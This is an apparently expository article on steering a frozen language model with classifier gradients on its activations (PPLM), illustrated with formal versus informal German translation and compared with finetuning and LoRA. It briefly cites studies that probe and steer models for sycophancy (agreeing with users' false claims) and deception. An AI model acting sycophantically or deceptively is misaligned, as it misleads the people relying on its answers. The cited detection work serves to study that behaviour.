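# Steering a frozen language model with classifier gradients on its activations: how it works, where it fails and how it compares with finetuning

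## Changing a model's output without changing its weights

Classifier guidance is a way to control what a language model writes without changing its weights. A developer trains a small classifier to recognise an attribute, such as a formal tone, from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. As the model generates text, a program repeatedly adjusts the activations in the direction that raises the classifier's estimate that the text has the attribute. The Plug and Play Language Model, or PPLM, introduced the method to text generation in December 2019. The main alternative is finetuning, which changes the model's weights by training it further on suitable examples.

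English has one word for "you", but German has "Sie" for strangers, customers and officials, and "du" for friends, family and children. A model translating "Are you coming tomorrow?" into German has to choose between "Kommen Sie morgen?" and "Kommst du morgen?", though the English doesn't indicate which to use. A bank writing to its customers would want to control that choice. In *How Transferable are Attribute Controllers on Pretrained Multilingual Translation Models?*, Liu and Niehues (2023) tested a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, a translation model covering 200 languages. Without intervention, it scored 45.6% formal and 54.4% informal on their English–German test set.

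### One token at a time

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To generate text, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*).

The verb sets the formality of such a sequence before the pronoun appears, since "Kommen" goes with "Sie" and "Kommst" with "du". If the verb splits into two tokens, its ending sets the formality. An intervention that starts at the pronoun is therefore too late to change it.

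A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they stay the same from one text to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each text. A frozen model is one whose weights are kept fixed.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, describe as a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a list of numbers (1,024 of them in Liu and Niehues's model), and each layer adds something to that list. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. At the top of the stack a matrix W converts the last hidden state h into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

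p(next token) = softmax(W h)

A different h gives different probabilities even though W has not moved, which is why editing activations can control the output at all.

Information passes from one token to another only through attention. For every token, each attention layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, then adds up their values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. In a translation model, an encoder processes the English sentence and a decoder generates the German, so the decoder's cache also holds keys and values for the English.

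Apart from the latest token, earlier text therefore influences the next token only through the cache. For this reason, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) edit the cache in *Plug and Play Language Models*, the paper that introduced PPLM, and describe the edits as "gradual reinterpretations of the past". The German words already written stay the same, but the changes to the stored keys and values make the next words more likely to be formal.

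### What a gradient is

The direction of the shift comes from a gradient. The gradient of a quantity that depends on a list of numbers is another list of the same length, which gives how fast the quantity rises as each number rises. Suppose a toy classifier computes a formality score of 3h₁ − h₂ from a hidden state with only two entries. The gradient is (3, −1). Adding a tenth of it to the hidden state raises h₁ by 0.3 and lowers h₂ by 0.1, which raises the score by 1.

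In a real network the gradient changes from point to point, so a program takes a small step, computes the gradient again and takes another. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, works backward through the model's calculation from the result to the numbers that produced it.

Classifier guidance uses gradients to change the model's activations to raise the log-probability of the wanted attribute, and it leaves the weights alone. Ordinary training also uses gradients, but it changes the weights to lower an error, the negative log-probability the model gave to the correct next token.

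### Two routes to "Sie"

A developer can finetune a model into a formal translator by continuing its training on English sentences paired with formal German ones. Liu and Niehues had 400 such pairs for each form in each language. Training took 30 weight updates on one language pair and 60 on five pairs together, and it produced one complete model for "Sie" and another for "du". They had also tried marking the wanted form with a tag in front of the source sentence, which might have let one model produce both forms, but the tags had too little effect with so little data. A finetuned model runs as fast as the original, but each version has to be stored in full. Here that meant two copies of 600 million numbers, and at the scale of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, each copy would have 175 billion.

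Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, removes most of that storage. It freezes each large matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then uses W + AB in place of W. If W is 1,024 by 1,024, it has 1,048,576 entries. With an inner dimension of 8, A and B together have 16,384, which is 64 times fewer. *LoRA* (2021) reported a 10,000-fold cut in trainable parameters on GPT-3 and a threefold cut in GPU memory, with quality equal to or better than full finetuning on the models it tested. A developer can add AB to W after training, so generation is no slower. Storage is therefore a good argument against keeping many fully finetuned models, but a much weaker one against finetuning in general. Liu and Niehues compared guidance only with full finetuning, not with LoRA.

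For classifier guidance, the researchers ran the frozen translator on the same labelled sentences, collected the hidden states from its last layer, and trained a classifier on them to tell formal from informal. The classifier has two layers, the first mapping 1,024 numbers to 256 and the second mapping 256 to 2. It has about 263,000 weights, compared with the translator's 600 million. One stored copy of the translator and one classifier handle both formal and informal translation. Switching from the formal "Sie" to the informal "du" means following the gradient for the other class.

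Classifier guidance slows generation. Liu and Niehues's program made five gradient updates for every token and took around 30 minutes to translate 600 test sentences, or about three seconds each. They call speed a main downside and say the method needs to be faster before it is realistic for deployed systems. Finetuning needs backward passes only during training, whereas guidance needs them for every sentence it translates. Finetuning is therefore better for a service that handles millions of sentences in one fixed style, but guidance may suit someone who wants many attributes and uses each of them rarely.

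Steering and finetuning also need somewhat different labelled data, even when the quantity is the same. A classifier needs both formal and informal examples to learn to separate them, while a model can be finetuned to write formally on formal examples alone. But the finetuning examples have to be worth imitating, because the model picks up their vocabulary and subject matter along with their formality, whereas a classifier's examples only need correct labels. Dathathri and colleagues, for example, trained their sentiment classifier on film reviews and then steered text that began with "The potato" or "The country". To steer towards a topic, such as science or religion, they used no labelled text, only a list of words associated with it.

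*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) describes steering as easy to reverse and finetuning as hard to reverse. It classifies methods of adapting a trained model by whether they change its weights (finetuning), its input (prompting) or its activations (steering). Setting PPLM's strength to zero gives back the original model exactly, whereas undoing full finetuning requires a saved copy of the original weights.

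### Why an existing model and a separate classifier can be combined

A formal translator is a model of p(x|a), the probability of a text x given that it has the attribute a. An ordinary language model provides only p(x). Bayes' rule connects them. The probability that a text is x and also has the attribute can be written in two ways:

p(x, a) = p(x|a) p(a) = p(a|x) p(x)

Dividing by p(a) gives

p(x|a) = p(a|x) p(x) / p(a)

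The denominator is the overall share of formal text. It is the same whichever x is under consideration, so it affects no comparison between texts, and one can write

p(x|a) ∝ p(a|x) p(x)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". In translation every term also depends on the English sentence, and the derivation goes through unchanged.

Both factors on the right are within reach. The language model, which somebody has already trained at great expense, supplies p(x). A classifier supplies p(a|x), and judging whether a German sentence is formal is a far easier task than writing one. Neither has to know about the other in advance. Some invented numbers show how they combine:

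| Candidate translation | Model's p(x) | Classifier's probability of "formal" | Product | Share after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kommen Sie morgen? | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.4275 | 94% |
| Kommst du morgen? | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.0275 | 6% |
| Sie Sie Sie Sie | 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.00000099 | about 0% |

The classifier turns a slight preference for "du" into a strong one for "Sie". The term p(x) is needed because the string of pronouns in the bottom row has the highest classifier score, and only its near-zero probability under the language model rules it out.

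Bayes' rule is exact, but it is hard to apply here for two reasons. The classifier must be right about any text the language model might produce, including text unlike anything the classifier was trained on. And nobody can fill in the whole table, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁴ sequences of length 20. One way round the second problem is reranking, which means generating a handful of candidates and keeping the one that scores best. Dathathri and colleagues point out that translation researchers had already used the same equation to rescore candidates. But reranking can only choose among the candidates the model generates, so if the model almost never writes "Sie", there may be no candidate that contains it.

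The alternative is to move towards better candidates with gradients. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and p(a) drops out because it does not depend on x:

∇ log p(x|a) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(a|x)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient. One term points towards plausible text and the other towards formal text. Words are discrete, so a step can't go a tenth of the way from "du" to "Sie". Activations vary continuously, so for text the steps have to be applied to them.

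### From images to text

The recipe comes from image generation, where pixels vary continuously to begin with. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, which appeared at a conference in 2017, combined a network that generates images with a separate, replaceable network that recognises what is in them. Starting from some image x and a wanted class y, their program repeated the update

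x ← x + ε₁ ∇ log p(x) + ε₂ ∇ log p(y|x) + noise

The ε₁ term moves the image towards something that looks like a generic picture, the ε₂ term moves it towards the wanted class, and the noise, scaled by ε₃, keeps the results varied. Earlier methods that in effect set ε₁ to zero produced "fooling" images, which the classifier labels with high confidence but in which a person recognises nothing. "Sie Sie Sie Sie" is the equivalent failure in text.

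"Plug and play" refers to swapping the recogniser. When Nguyen and colleagues plugged in a network trained on 205 kinds of scene, the same generator produced images of hotel rooms and alleys, classes it hadn't been trained on. With a captioning network it produced images from written descriptions, though at lower quality, and some fooling images reappeared. Changing pixels directly worked badly, and they got better results by changing a hidden code, a vector of 4,096 numbers that the generator turns into a picture. PPLM does the equivalent for text by changing the language model's activations.

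Jason Yosinski was an author of both papers. PPLM replaces the image generator with the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model (by 2026, Jurafsky and Martin put the largest models at many trillions). It also replaces the hidden code with the key-value cache, and the image recogniser with an attribute classifier. The classifier needs about a thousand trainable parameters per attribute, and the word-list version needs none. Uber's 2019 announcement of the method, *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models*, compares the classifier and the language model to a field mouse steering a woolly mammoth. CTRL, a 2019 model with 1.6 billion parameters, learned p(x|a) directly from text marked with some 50 control codes, which were fixed before training.

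Dathathri and colleagues write that they sample from the combined model by following gradients "in a manner inspired by" the image sampler of Nguyen and colleagues. PPLM's samples from p(x|a) are only approximate, as were the image sampler's. Both methods are based on the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which proposes a noisy uphill step and then accepts or rejects it by a rule that corrects the errors of a finite step size. Nguyen and colleagues dropped the accept-or-reject step because it requires computing p(x) itself, and they got their best images with the noise setting close to zero, at 10⁻¹⁷.

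Unlike the image sampler, PPLM adds no noise to its edits, so chance enters only when the program draws a token. The image sampler could also revise the whole picture at every step, whereas PPLM makes a few edits (three to ten in practice) before choosing each token and cannot change the token afterwards. If the first word is "Kommst", no later edit can turn it into "Kommen". Setting the control to "formal" therefore pushes the model towards "Sie" with adjustable strength, but the user has to measure how often "Sie" appears and whether the German around it is still good.

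## Training a classifier on the model's activations

To build a formality classifier, a developer collects sentences labelled as formal or informal, runs them through the frozen model and records the hidden states. The developer then reduces each sentence's states to one vector and trains a small classifier on the vectors. This takes little data or computing power. However, the classifier learns whatever separates the two sets of sentences, which may not be formality. If all the formal sentences came from bank letters and all the informal ones from chats between friends, the classifier could reach high accuracy by detecting whether a sentence is about banking.

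Liu and Niehues reduced that risk with CoCoA-MT, a data set that gives each English sentence both a formal and an informal translation. They had 400 sentences for each form of address but only 194 for each grammatical gender. The gender sentences were all short and artificial, such as "La actriz terminó su trabajo" and "El actor terminó su trabajo" (the actress, or the actor, finished the work).

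Pairing doesn't rule out every shortcut a classifier could learn. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) trained classifiers to recognise sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim. Agreement with a true claim looks the same in text, so 29% of the negative examples were agreements with true claims. A classifier that had learned only to spot agreement would misclassify them.

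A translation model normally writes its own German, which might not match the label. Liu and Niehues therefore used forced decoding, in which they fed the English sentence to the encoder and the labelled German to the decoder. They recorded the hidden states of the last decoder layer, which are the states the model would have had if it had written that German itself. GPT-2 has no encoder, so Dathathri and colleagues only had to run the labelled text through it. Because the weights never change, a developer can save the states once and train any number of classifiers on them.

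### One vector per sentence

A sentence of 20 tokens gives 20 hidden states, but the classifier needs one vector. Both groups averaged the states, which is called mean pooling. Liu and Niehues also tried two alternatives for English–German formality. Mean pooling gave 86.7% accuracy on their development set, a cumulative sum of the states gave 73.0%, and a classifier that judged each token separately gave 66.1%. Judging single tokens probably did worst because many German words don't have separate formal and informal versions. The sum also grows with the length of the text, so the classifier has to handle small vectors at the start of a sentence and large ones at the end.

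Averaging over tokens, or mean pooling, suits German formality because the evidence is spread over pronouns, verb endings and possessives, but it suits some other attributes less well. Bajwa and Poesio compared pooling methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the attribute scores higher than a random example without it, so 0.5 is chance. Recognising high-stakes conversations depends on the whole situation, and mean pooling reached 0.774 on unfamiliar conversations, while the last token alone reached 0.69. The sycophancy replies followed a template and differed mostly in the final word, so the last token did best, at 0.879, and mean pooling did worst. A third method, attention pooling, learns how much weight to give each token. It did well on both attributes, and in one sycophantic reply it put 38% of the weight on the deciding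 word.

The choice of tokens to average also matters. In the high-stakes data, 53% of the tokens in a training example were chat-template markers, which were identical in both classes. Bajwa and Poesio left them out because they diluted the signal.

During generation, the average covers only the tokens so far. A classifier trained on averages over whole texts, as Dathathri and colleagues' was, therefore has to classify an average of only two or three states at the start. Its accuracy on complete sentences may overstate its accuracy on those first few words, which often determine the formality of a German question.

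### A word list, a linear layer or a small network

The simplest attribute model is the word list, or bag of words, which Dathathri and colleagues define as

log p(a|x) = log( p(w₁) + p(w₂) + … + p(wₖ) )

where w₁ to wₖ are the words on a list and p(wᵢ) is the probability that the language model gives to wᵢ as the next token. Their science list has 48 words, from "astronomy" to "weigh", and their space list has 18. Suppose the listed words have a total probability of 0.4%. The logarithm is then −5.5, and an edit that raises the total to 4% brings it up to −3.2. These probabilities depend on the activations, so the formula has a gradient with respect to them even though nobody has trained anything.

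The gradient also favours words that fit. Writing S for the sum of the probabilities,

∇ log S = Σ (p(wᵢ)/S) ∇ log p(wᵢ)

so each word gets a push in proportion to its share of the total. After "A potato contains a lot of", most of the push would go to "energy" and hardly any to "telescope".

A word list works for topics, but it can't capture many other attributes, such as formality in German. The formal "you", "Sie", can also mean "she" or "they" at the start of a sentence, and when it follows a verb, it comes too late to influence that verb.

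For sentiment and toxicity, Dathathri and colleagues trained a single linear layer on the mean hidden state h̄:

p(a|x) = softmax(V h̄ + b)

V holds one row of weights per class and b one number per class. The model they steered, GPT-2 medium, has hidden states of 1,024 numbers, so a layer with two classes has 1,024 × 2 + 2 = 2,050 parameters. Its gradient is simple too. If v₁ is the row for the wanted class and v₂ the row for the other,

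∇ log p(a|x) = (1 − p(a|x)) (v₁ − v₂)

with respect to h̄. The direction v₁ − v₂ is the same for every text, and only the length changes, shrinking as the classifier becomes more confident.

Liu and Niehues's classifier has two layers, with a function called ReLU between them that sets negative numbers to zero. ReLU switches off different units for different sentences, so the direction of the gradient varies with the text. The first layer has 1,024 × 256 + 256 parameters and the second has 256 × 2 + 2, for a total of 262,914. Their gender classifier has a third class, for neutral sentences, which brings the total to 263,171.

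The second layer helps when no linear boundary separates the classes well. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes an experiment in which a non-linear classifier recovered syntactic structure more accurately than linear ones across several languages. The survey concludes that a linear classifier's failure doesn't show that the information is absent.

The two-layer network has a greater risk of memorising its training data, since with 800 German sentences it has more than 300 parameters for each one. Liu and Niehues kept training short, at 100 updates for a single language, 250 for several languages together and 25 for gender, in batches of about 32,000 tokens. They used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.002. They set dropout, which switches off random units during training, and label smoothing, which moves the targets slightly away from certainty, to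 0.1 each.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used a stricter safeguard. It trained each two-layer classifier a second time on a control task, to measure how well the classifier could score through capacity alone. A task counted as decodable only if the real classifier ranked the right answer in its top ten at least 10% of the time and beat the control by at least five percentage points.

### Why an accurate classifier can steer badly

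Dathathri and colleagues' classifier was trained on film reviews and could still steer text about potatoes, so at least part of what it had learned applies outside film. But one of the positive samples begins "The chicken was delicious – wonderfully moist, perfectly delicious", which reads like a restaurant review. That may be chance, or the gradient may have pulled the text towards reviews as well as towards praise. The classifier wasn't trained to distinguish the two, since every text in its training data was a review and its score depends only on what separates positive reviews from negative ones.

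Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared detection with steering for 500 concepts in two of Google's Gemma-2 models. They computed two directions for each concept from 144 examples. One was the weight vector of a linear classifier, and the other was the mean difference, which is the average hidden state with the concept minus the average without it. The two detected the concepts equally well, with AUROCs of 0.940 and 0.942. The researchers then added each direction to the hidden states during generation, and a language model graded the resulting text from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance and fluency combined. The classifier's direction scored 0.098 and the mean difference 0.239. Both scores are low, but the gap is large for two directions that detect equally well. Detection on this data was also rather easy, since a classifier that used only word counts rather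 than activations reached an AUROC of 0.914.

Part of the reason is statistical. Suppose a hidden state has two entries. The first is higher by 1, on average, in formal sentences. The second follows sentence length and has the same average in both classes. Within each class both entries have a variance of 1, and they correlate at 0.8, so long sentences tend to have a high first entry whether they are formal or not. The mean difference is (1, 0). The best linear classifier, for normally distributed data, is

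w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the mean difference and Σ is the covariance within the classes. Here that gives (1, −0.8). Subtracting the second entry cancels the variation due to length, and the classes end up 1.67 standard deviations apart instead of 1. For detection this is a clear gain. As a steering direction it is worse, because every unit of movement towards formality comes with a movement of 0.8 in an entry that has nothing to do with formality.

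Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested how much this matters in practice. They built a series of directions running from a covariance-adjusted classifier to the mean difference and tried them in three chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They set the steering strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was nearer the mean difference than the best direction for detection. Steering with the best classifier had 21–64% of the mean difference's effect for truthfulness and 99–111% for sentiment. Sentiment, one of the main attributes in the PPLM experiments, is thus a favourable case, and good results with it are weak evidence that the method will work for untested attributes.

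A classifier can also rely on features that the model hardly uses when it answers. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found this in a linear classifier for truth in Gemma-2-9B. They split the activations into thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent each activation vector as a sum of a few features. They ranked the features twice, by their weight in the classifier and by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them. The top 100 features in each ranking shared only 12.

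Removing the shared features changed the model's answer on 13–27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the classifier weighted heavily changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. In repeated runs the difference was smaller, with averages of 10.5% and 5.9%, but the order stayed the same. The classifier's score, however, shifted most when the removed features were those that had little effect on the answers. This is worrying for guidance, which changes the activations in whatever way raises the classifier's score most quickly.

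These experiments all add a fixed direction to the hidden states or remove features from them. Classifier guidance instead sends the gradient back through the model's own layers to the key-value cache, which might make up for some of the classifier's faults, though none of the studies tested this. Their results are a good reason not to take a classifier's accuracy as proof of control, but they don't measure how much control a guided model loses.

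Accuracy is still a sensible first filter, because a classifier barely above chance is unlikely to steer anything. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested directions that predict when a model will give way and change its answer. Removing a direction with a detection score of 0.632 had no effect, although the score was statistically significant, and neither did removing one with a score of 0.710. Removing one with a score of 0.778 reduced the rate of answer changes by 4.8 percentage points.

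The second test has to be on generated text. Bajwa and Poesio measured steering by asking the model whether a transcript showed the behaviour and by having another model grade what the steered model wrote. On one set of deception scenarios, steering along the mean difference moved the answers about the transcripts by up to 35% of the gap between honest and deceptive examples. The grades for deception in the generated text moved by at most 1.3 points on a ten-point scale, whichever direction they used. A developer who checked only the answers about the transcripts would have overestimated how well the steering worked.

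### Choosing the layer and the token position

Liu and Niehues suggest that, because the last decoder layer is so close to the output, its states hold more information about words than about subject matter, which would suit a formality classifier.

Researchers have found that how accurately a classifier detects a concept at a layer doesn't reliably predict how well steering works there. In a 32-layer Llama model, Bajwa and Poesio detected high-stakes conversations best at layer 20 and sycophancy best at layer 19, but steering worked best in layers 6 to 10 for both. The best layers for detection and steering overlapped only for deception, at layer 12 for detection and layers 11 to 15 for steering. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) reports that empathy could be detected equally well at two layers of a Qwen model, but steering succeeded 58.3% of the time at one and 75%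 at the other.

In speech models, how well a layer reveals a trait of the speaker only sometimes predicts how much steering at that layer helps. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found no correlation between the two for the speaker's sex or gender in Whisper, a speech recogniser. Detection was best at layer 9 and steering at layer 23. For speakers' age in another model, HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, with detection best at layer 13 and steering at layer 12.

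Classifier guidance trains the classifier on activations from one layer but edits the keys and values of every layer. The only layer to choose is therefore the one used to train the classifier, and the most reliable way to choose it is to compare steered text from a few candidate layers.

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared sources of activations for steering vectors in three chat models and found that token position made a large difference. Vectors from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, just before the model began to answer, succeeded 47.6% of the time on average. Vectors averaged over finished answers that displayed the behaviour, without the prompt, succeeded 19.8% of the time, and vectors averaged over both prompt and answer succeeded 42.6% of the time. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best layer and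 strength for each source. Ye and colleagues conclude that the useful signal lies in what the model is about to do, and that averages over answers work to the extent that the model is still in the middle of the behaviour.

They tested no trained classifiers, and their finding is hard to apply directly to formality data like CoCoA-MT. The formal and informal translations share the same English source, which doesn't specify either form. Up to the first German word that differs, the model has processed identical text, so its hidden states are identical and a classifier can learn nothing from them. The states differ at later positions, such as after "Können Sie mir", where the model is likely to continue with "Ihre" rather than "deine". Mean pooling mixes these states with those of words unrelated to formality. To get a usable signal from before the first formal word, a developer would have to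 specify the formality in the input, and Liu and Niehues found that the tags they tried had little effect on their translation model.

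## Turning the classifier's gradient into an edit at each token

PPLM edits the key-value cache before every token it generates. Suppose a user wants GPT-2 to continue "The potato" in a positive tone. The cache, H, already holds the keys and values for "The", and "potato" is the latest token. To choose the next one, the program works through these steps:

1. It runs the model on "potato" together with the cache, which gives a probability for every possible next token.
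2. It computes the attribute score, log p(a|x), from a word list or a classifier.
3. It runs backpropagation from the score to the cache, which gives the gradient for every stored key and value.
4. It moves the keys and values a small step along the gradient.
5. It repeats steps 1 to 4, each time from the cache as edited so far, until it has made three to ten updates.
6. It runs the model once more with the edited cache, which gives new probabilities for the next token.
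7. It draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

The edits accumulate over the text. A modified copy of the script that Uber AI released carries the edited cache from step 6 over to the next token. The script also runs the unmodified model on the whole text before each token to get unedited probabilities for comparison.

### The size and direction of a step

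Dathathri and colleagues call the edit ΔH. It starts at zero for each new token, and the program updates it by the rule

ΔH ← ΔH + α g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

Here p(a | H + ΔH) is the attribute probability p(a|x), written as a function of the cache because the words so far are fixed and only the cache can change. The gradient g has one entry for each number in the cache, and ‖g‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The step size α scales each change to the cache, and the exponent γ sets how much the gradient's length affects the size of that change.

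With γ = 0 this would be ordinary gradient ascent, where the step's length is proportional to the gradient's. With γ = 1 the program divides the gradient by its length, so every step has length α. With γ = 1.5 shorter gradients give longer steps. For example, a gradient of length 4 gives a step of length 0.5α, and a gradient of length 0.01 gives a step of length 10α.

Dathathri and colleagues used γ = 1.5 for topics, but they divided by the largest gradient length so far in the text rather than by the current one. If the largest length so far is 4, a gradient of length 0.01 gives a step of only 0.00125α. They wanted a topic word to appear at least once in a passage rather than at every opportunity.

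The sentiment experiments used γ = 1, which has the drawback of making every edit the same size, even though the direction still adapts to the text. In "Kommen Sie morgen?", for example, the choice of verb form settles the formality and the choice of "morgen" hardly affects it, but a program with γ = 1 makes equally large edits before both words.

GPT-2 medium has 24 layers, and each stores a 1,024-number key and a 1,024-number value for every token, so each token adds 49,152 editable numbers. The program normalises the gradient separately for each layer. With ten updates of 0.03, the published setting for sentiment, the keys and values of any one layer therefore move by at most 0.3 in total before each new token.

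### Why the edit goes into the cache

Later tokens attend to the stored keys and values, so an edit there keeps affecting the text that follows. Changing a key changes how much weight later tokens give to an earlier word, and changing a value changes what that word contributes. If an edit shifts the values stored for "potato", every later token that attends to "potato" receives the shifted version. Editing the last hidden state would change the next token's probabilities more directly, but later tokens never attend to that state, so the edit would affect only one choice.

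Editing the cache also raises the probability of related words that aren't on the topic's word list. In one science sample from Dathathri and colleagues, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before "laws", the first word from the science list. Simply multiplying the probabilities of the listed words would not make related words more likely in this way.

When steering with word lists, the researchers edited only the cache entries for the five most recent tokens, so each entry went through at most five rounds of edits. Limiting the edits this way took less computation and gave more fluent text. They edited the whole cache when steering with classifiers.

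### Getting a gradient through the choice of a word

A word list needs no special treatment because its score is a sum of next-token probabilities, which depend smoothly on the cache. However, the modified copy of the Uber AI script drops every listed word that splits into more than one token, so a long or rare word may have no effect.

A classifier is harder to use because it scores hidden states, and the hidden state that would show whether the next word is positive doesn't exist until the program has chosen that word. The gradient can't pass through that choice. Suppose a tiny edit raises the probability of "delicious" from 10% to 10.1%. The program will almost always draw the same token, so the next hidden state and the classifier's score won't change, and the gradient is zero.

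Dathathri and colleagues get round this by feeding in a blend of all possible next tokens. A transformer begins by looking up each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the bottom of the stack. In place of one token's embedding e(w), the program supplies the average

ē = Σ p̃(w) e(w)

where p̃(w) is the probability of token w under the edited cache. If the model gave "Sie" 62% and "du" 38%, the average would be 0.62 e(Sie) + 0.38 e(du). The model processes this soft next token as if it were a word, and the classifier scores the mean hidden state with the soft token included. A small change to the cache now changes the probabilities, the average, the hidden state and the score, so backpropagation works all the way through.

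The result is a biased estimate of the score that real words would get, because a network's output for an average input is not the average of its outputs. For example, the ReLU function gives 0 for −1 and 1 for 1, an average of 0.5, but it gives 0 for the average input, which is 0. Dathathri and colleagues considered two established alternatives. REINFORCE estimates a gradient from randomly drawn tokens and their scores, and the Gumbel-softmax trick replaces the random draw with a smooth approximation. They rejected both because they expected slower convergence. They also decided against picking whichever token the classifier scores highest, since that would make the texts less varied and could make the language worse.

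The program looks only one token ahead. It can favour "Kommen" over "Kommst" if the classifier has learned that "Kommen" is a formal verb form, but not because "Sie" would come later.

The Uber AI script treats all the other hidden states in the average as constants, so the classifier's gradient can reach the cache only through the next-token probabilities. This gives some protection against edits that raise the classifier's score without changing the text. Such edits are possible when a classifier relies on features with little effect on the model's answers, as the truth classifier studied by Tiwari and colleagues partly did. PPLM can raise the score only by making some next tokens more likely than others, though the classifier may still favour the wrong tokens.

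### Keeping the text fluent

Uber notes that optimising for positivity alone can produce text such as "great great great great great". PPLM therefore also keeps the text probable under the original model, during and after the edit.

During the edit, the program subtracts a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With p for the original next-token distribution and p̃ for the edited one,

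KL(p̃‖p) = Σ p̃(w) log( p̃(w) / p(w) )

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal. If the original model gives "Sie" 62% and an edit makes it certain, the divergence is 0.48. If the edit makes certain a token that had one chance in a million, it is 13.8. The script uses KL(p̃‖p), which lets an edit rule out words but heavily penalizes promoting implausible ones. The reverse, KL(p‖p̃), would be infinite if an edit ruled out "du" completely, which is what a user who wants formal German needs.

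Dathathri and colleagues multiply the divergence by a weight λ of 0.01 before subtracting it from log p(a|x). This makes the penalty mild, since the one-in-a-million token lowers the objective by 0.14, while raising the classifier's probability from 0.55 to 0.77 increases it by 0.34. The program combines the two terms before normalising the gradient, so with γ = 1 a larger λ turns each step towards the original distribution without shortening it.

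After the edit, the program mixes the two distributions by geometric-mean fusion and draws the next token from

p̃(w)^γgm · p(w)^(1−γgm) / β

where β rescales the results to sum to one. The exponent γgm is separate from the γ in the update rule. At 1 it gives the edited distribution, at 0 the original, and Dathathri and colleagues found that 0.8 to 0.95 worked well. Suppose the edit leaves two tokens at 50% each, but the original model gave the second one chance in a million. Fusion at 0.9 cuts the second token to 20%, and fusion at 0.95 cuts it to 33%. A bad edit therefore loses much of its force but can still get through. The script then discards all but the ten likeliest tokens and draws from those.

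The last step, reranking, works on whole passages. The program generates r candidates, discards the repetitive ones and keeps those with the highest attribute score. To measure repetition, it divides the number of distinct single words, pairs and triples by the passage's length and averages the three results. A passage that repeats one word ten times scores about 0.1, far below the published thresholds of 0.85 and 0.9. The filter is needed because the same classifier guides the edits and ranks the candidates, so a passage that scores well only because of a flaw in the classifier may well rank first. Nonsense that isn't repetitive can still pass the filter.

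### Published settings

Dathathri and colleagues used these settings with GPT-2 medium:

| Setting | Six topics | Religion | Sentiment | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates per token | 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Step size α | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Exponent γ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| KL weight λ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fusion γgm | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Candidates r | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
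| Repetition threshold | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cache entries edited | last 5 tokens | last 5 tokens | all | all |

The six topics are politics, law, computers, space, science and the military. For topics, the researchers kept the best three candidates from one batch of ten. For sentiment, they kept the best one from each of three batches. For toxicity, they followed the gradient away from the attribute and generated a single candidate with no repetition filter, so none of the effect on toxicity comes from reranking.

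Anyone who copies these numbers into the released code may get poor results. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues warn in the repository that the best settings for the main version are "roughly off by a factor of 5" from those in the paper. The main version uses a different copy of GPT-2 and a different classifier, and the originals are in a separate folder. They don't say which settings are affected or whether those should be higher or lower. The step sizes in the example commands differ from the paper's by less than that, at 0.03 for a topic, against 0.01 in the paper, and 0.04 for sentiment, against 0.03. Using the paper's numbers in the main version could make PPLM look worse than it is in a comparison, and the researchers advise people who use it as a baseline either to run the original models or to tune the settings themselves.

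Step size and number of updates are best considered together. For sentiment, the suggested setting in the modified copy of the Uber AI script is 30 updates with a step size of 0.01, while the paper uses ten with a step size of 0.03. Both allow a total movement of 0.3 per layer, but the smaller steps follow the gradient more closely as it changes and take three times the computation.

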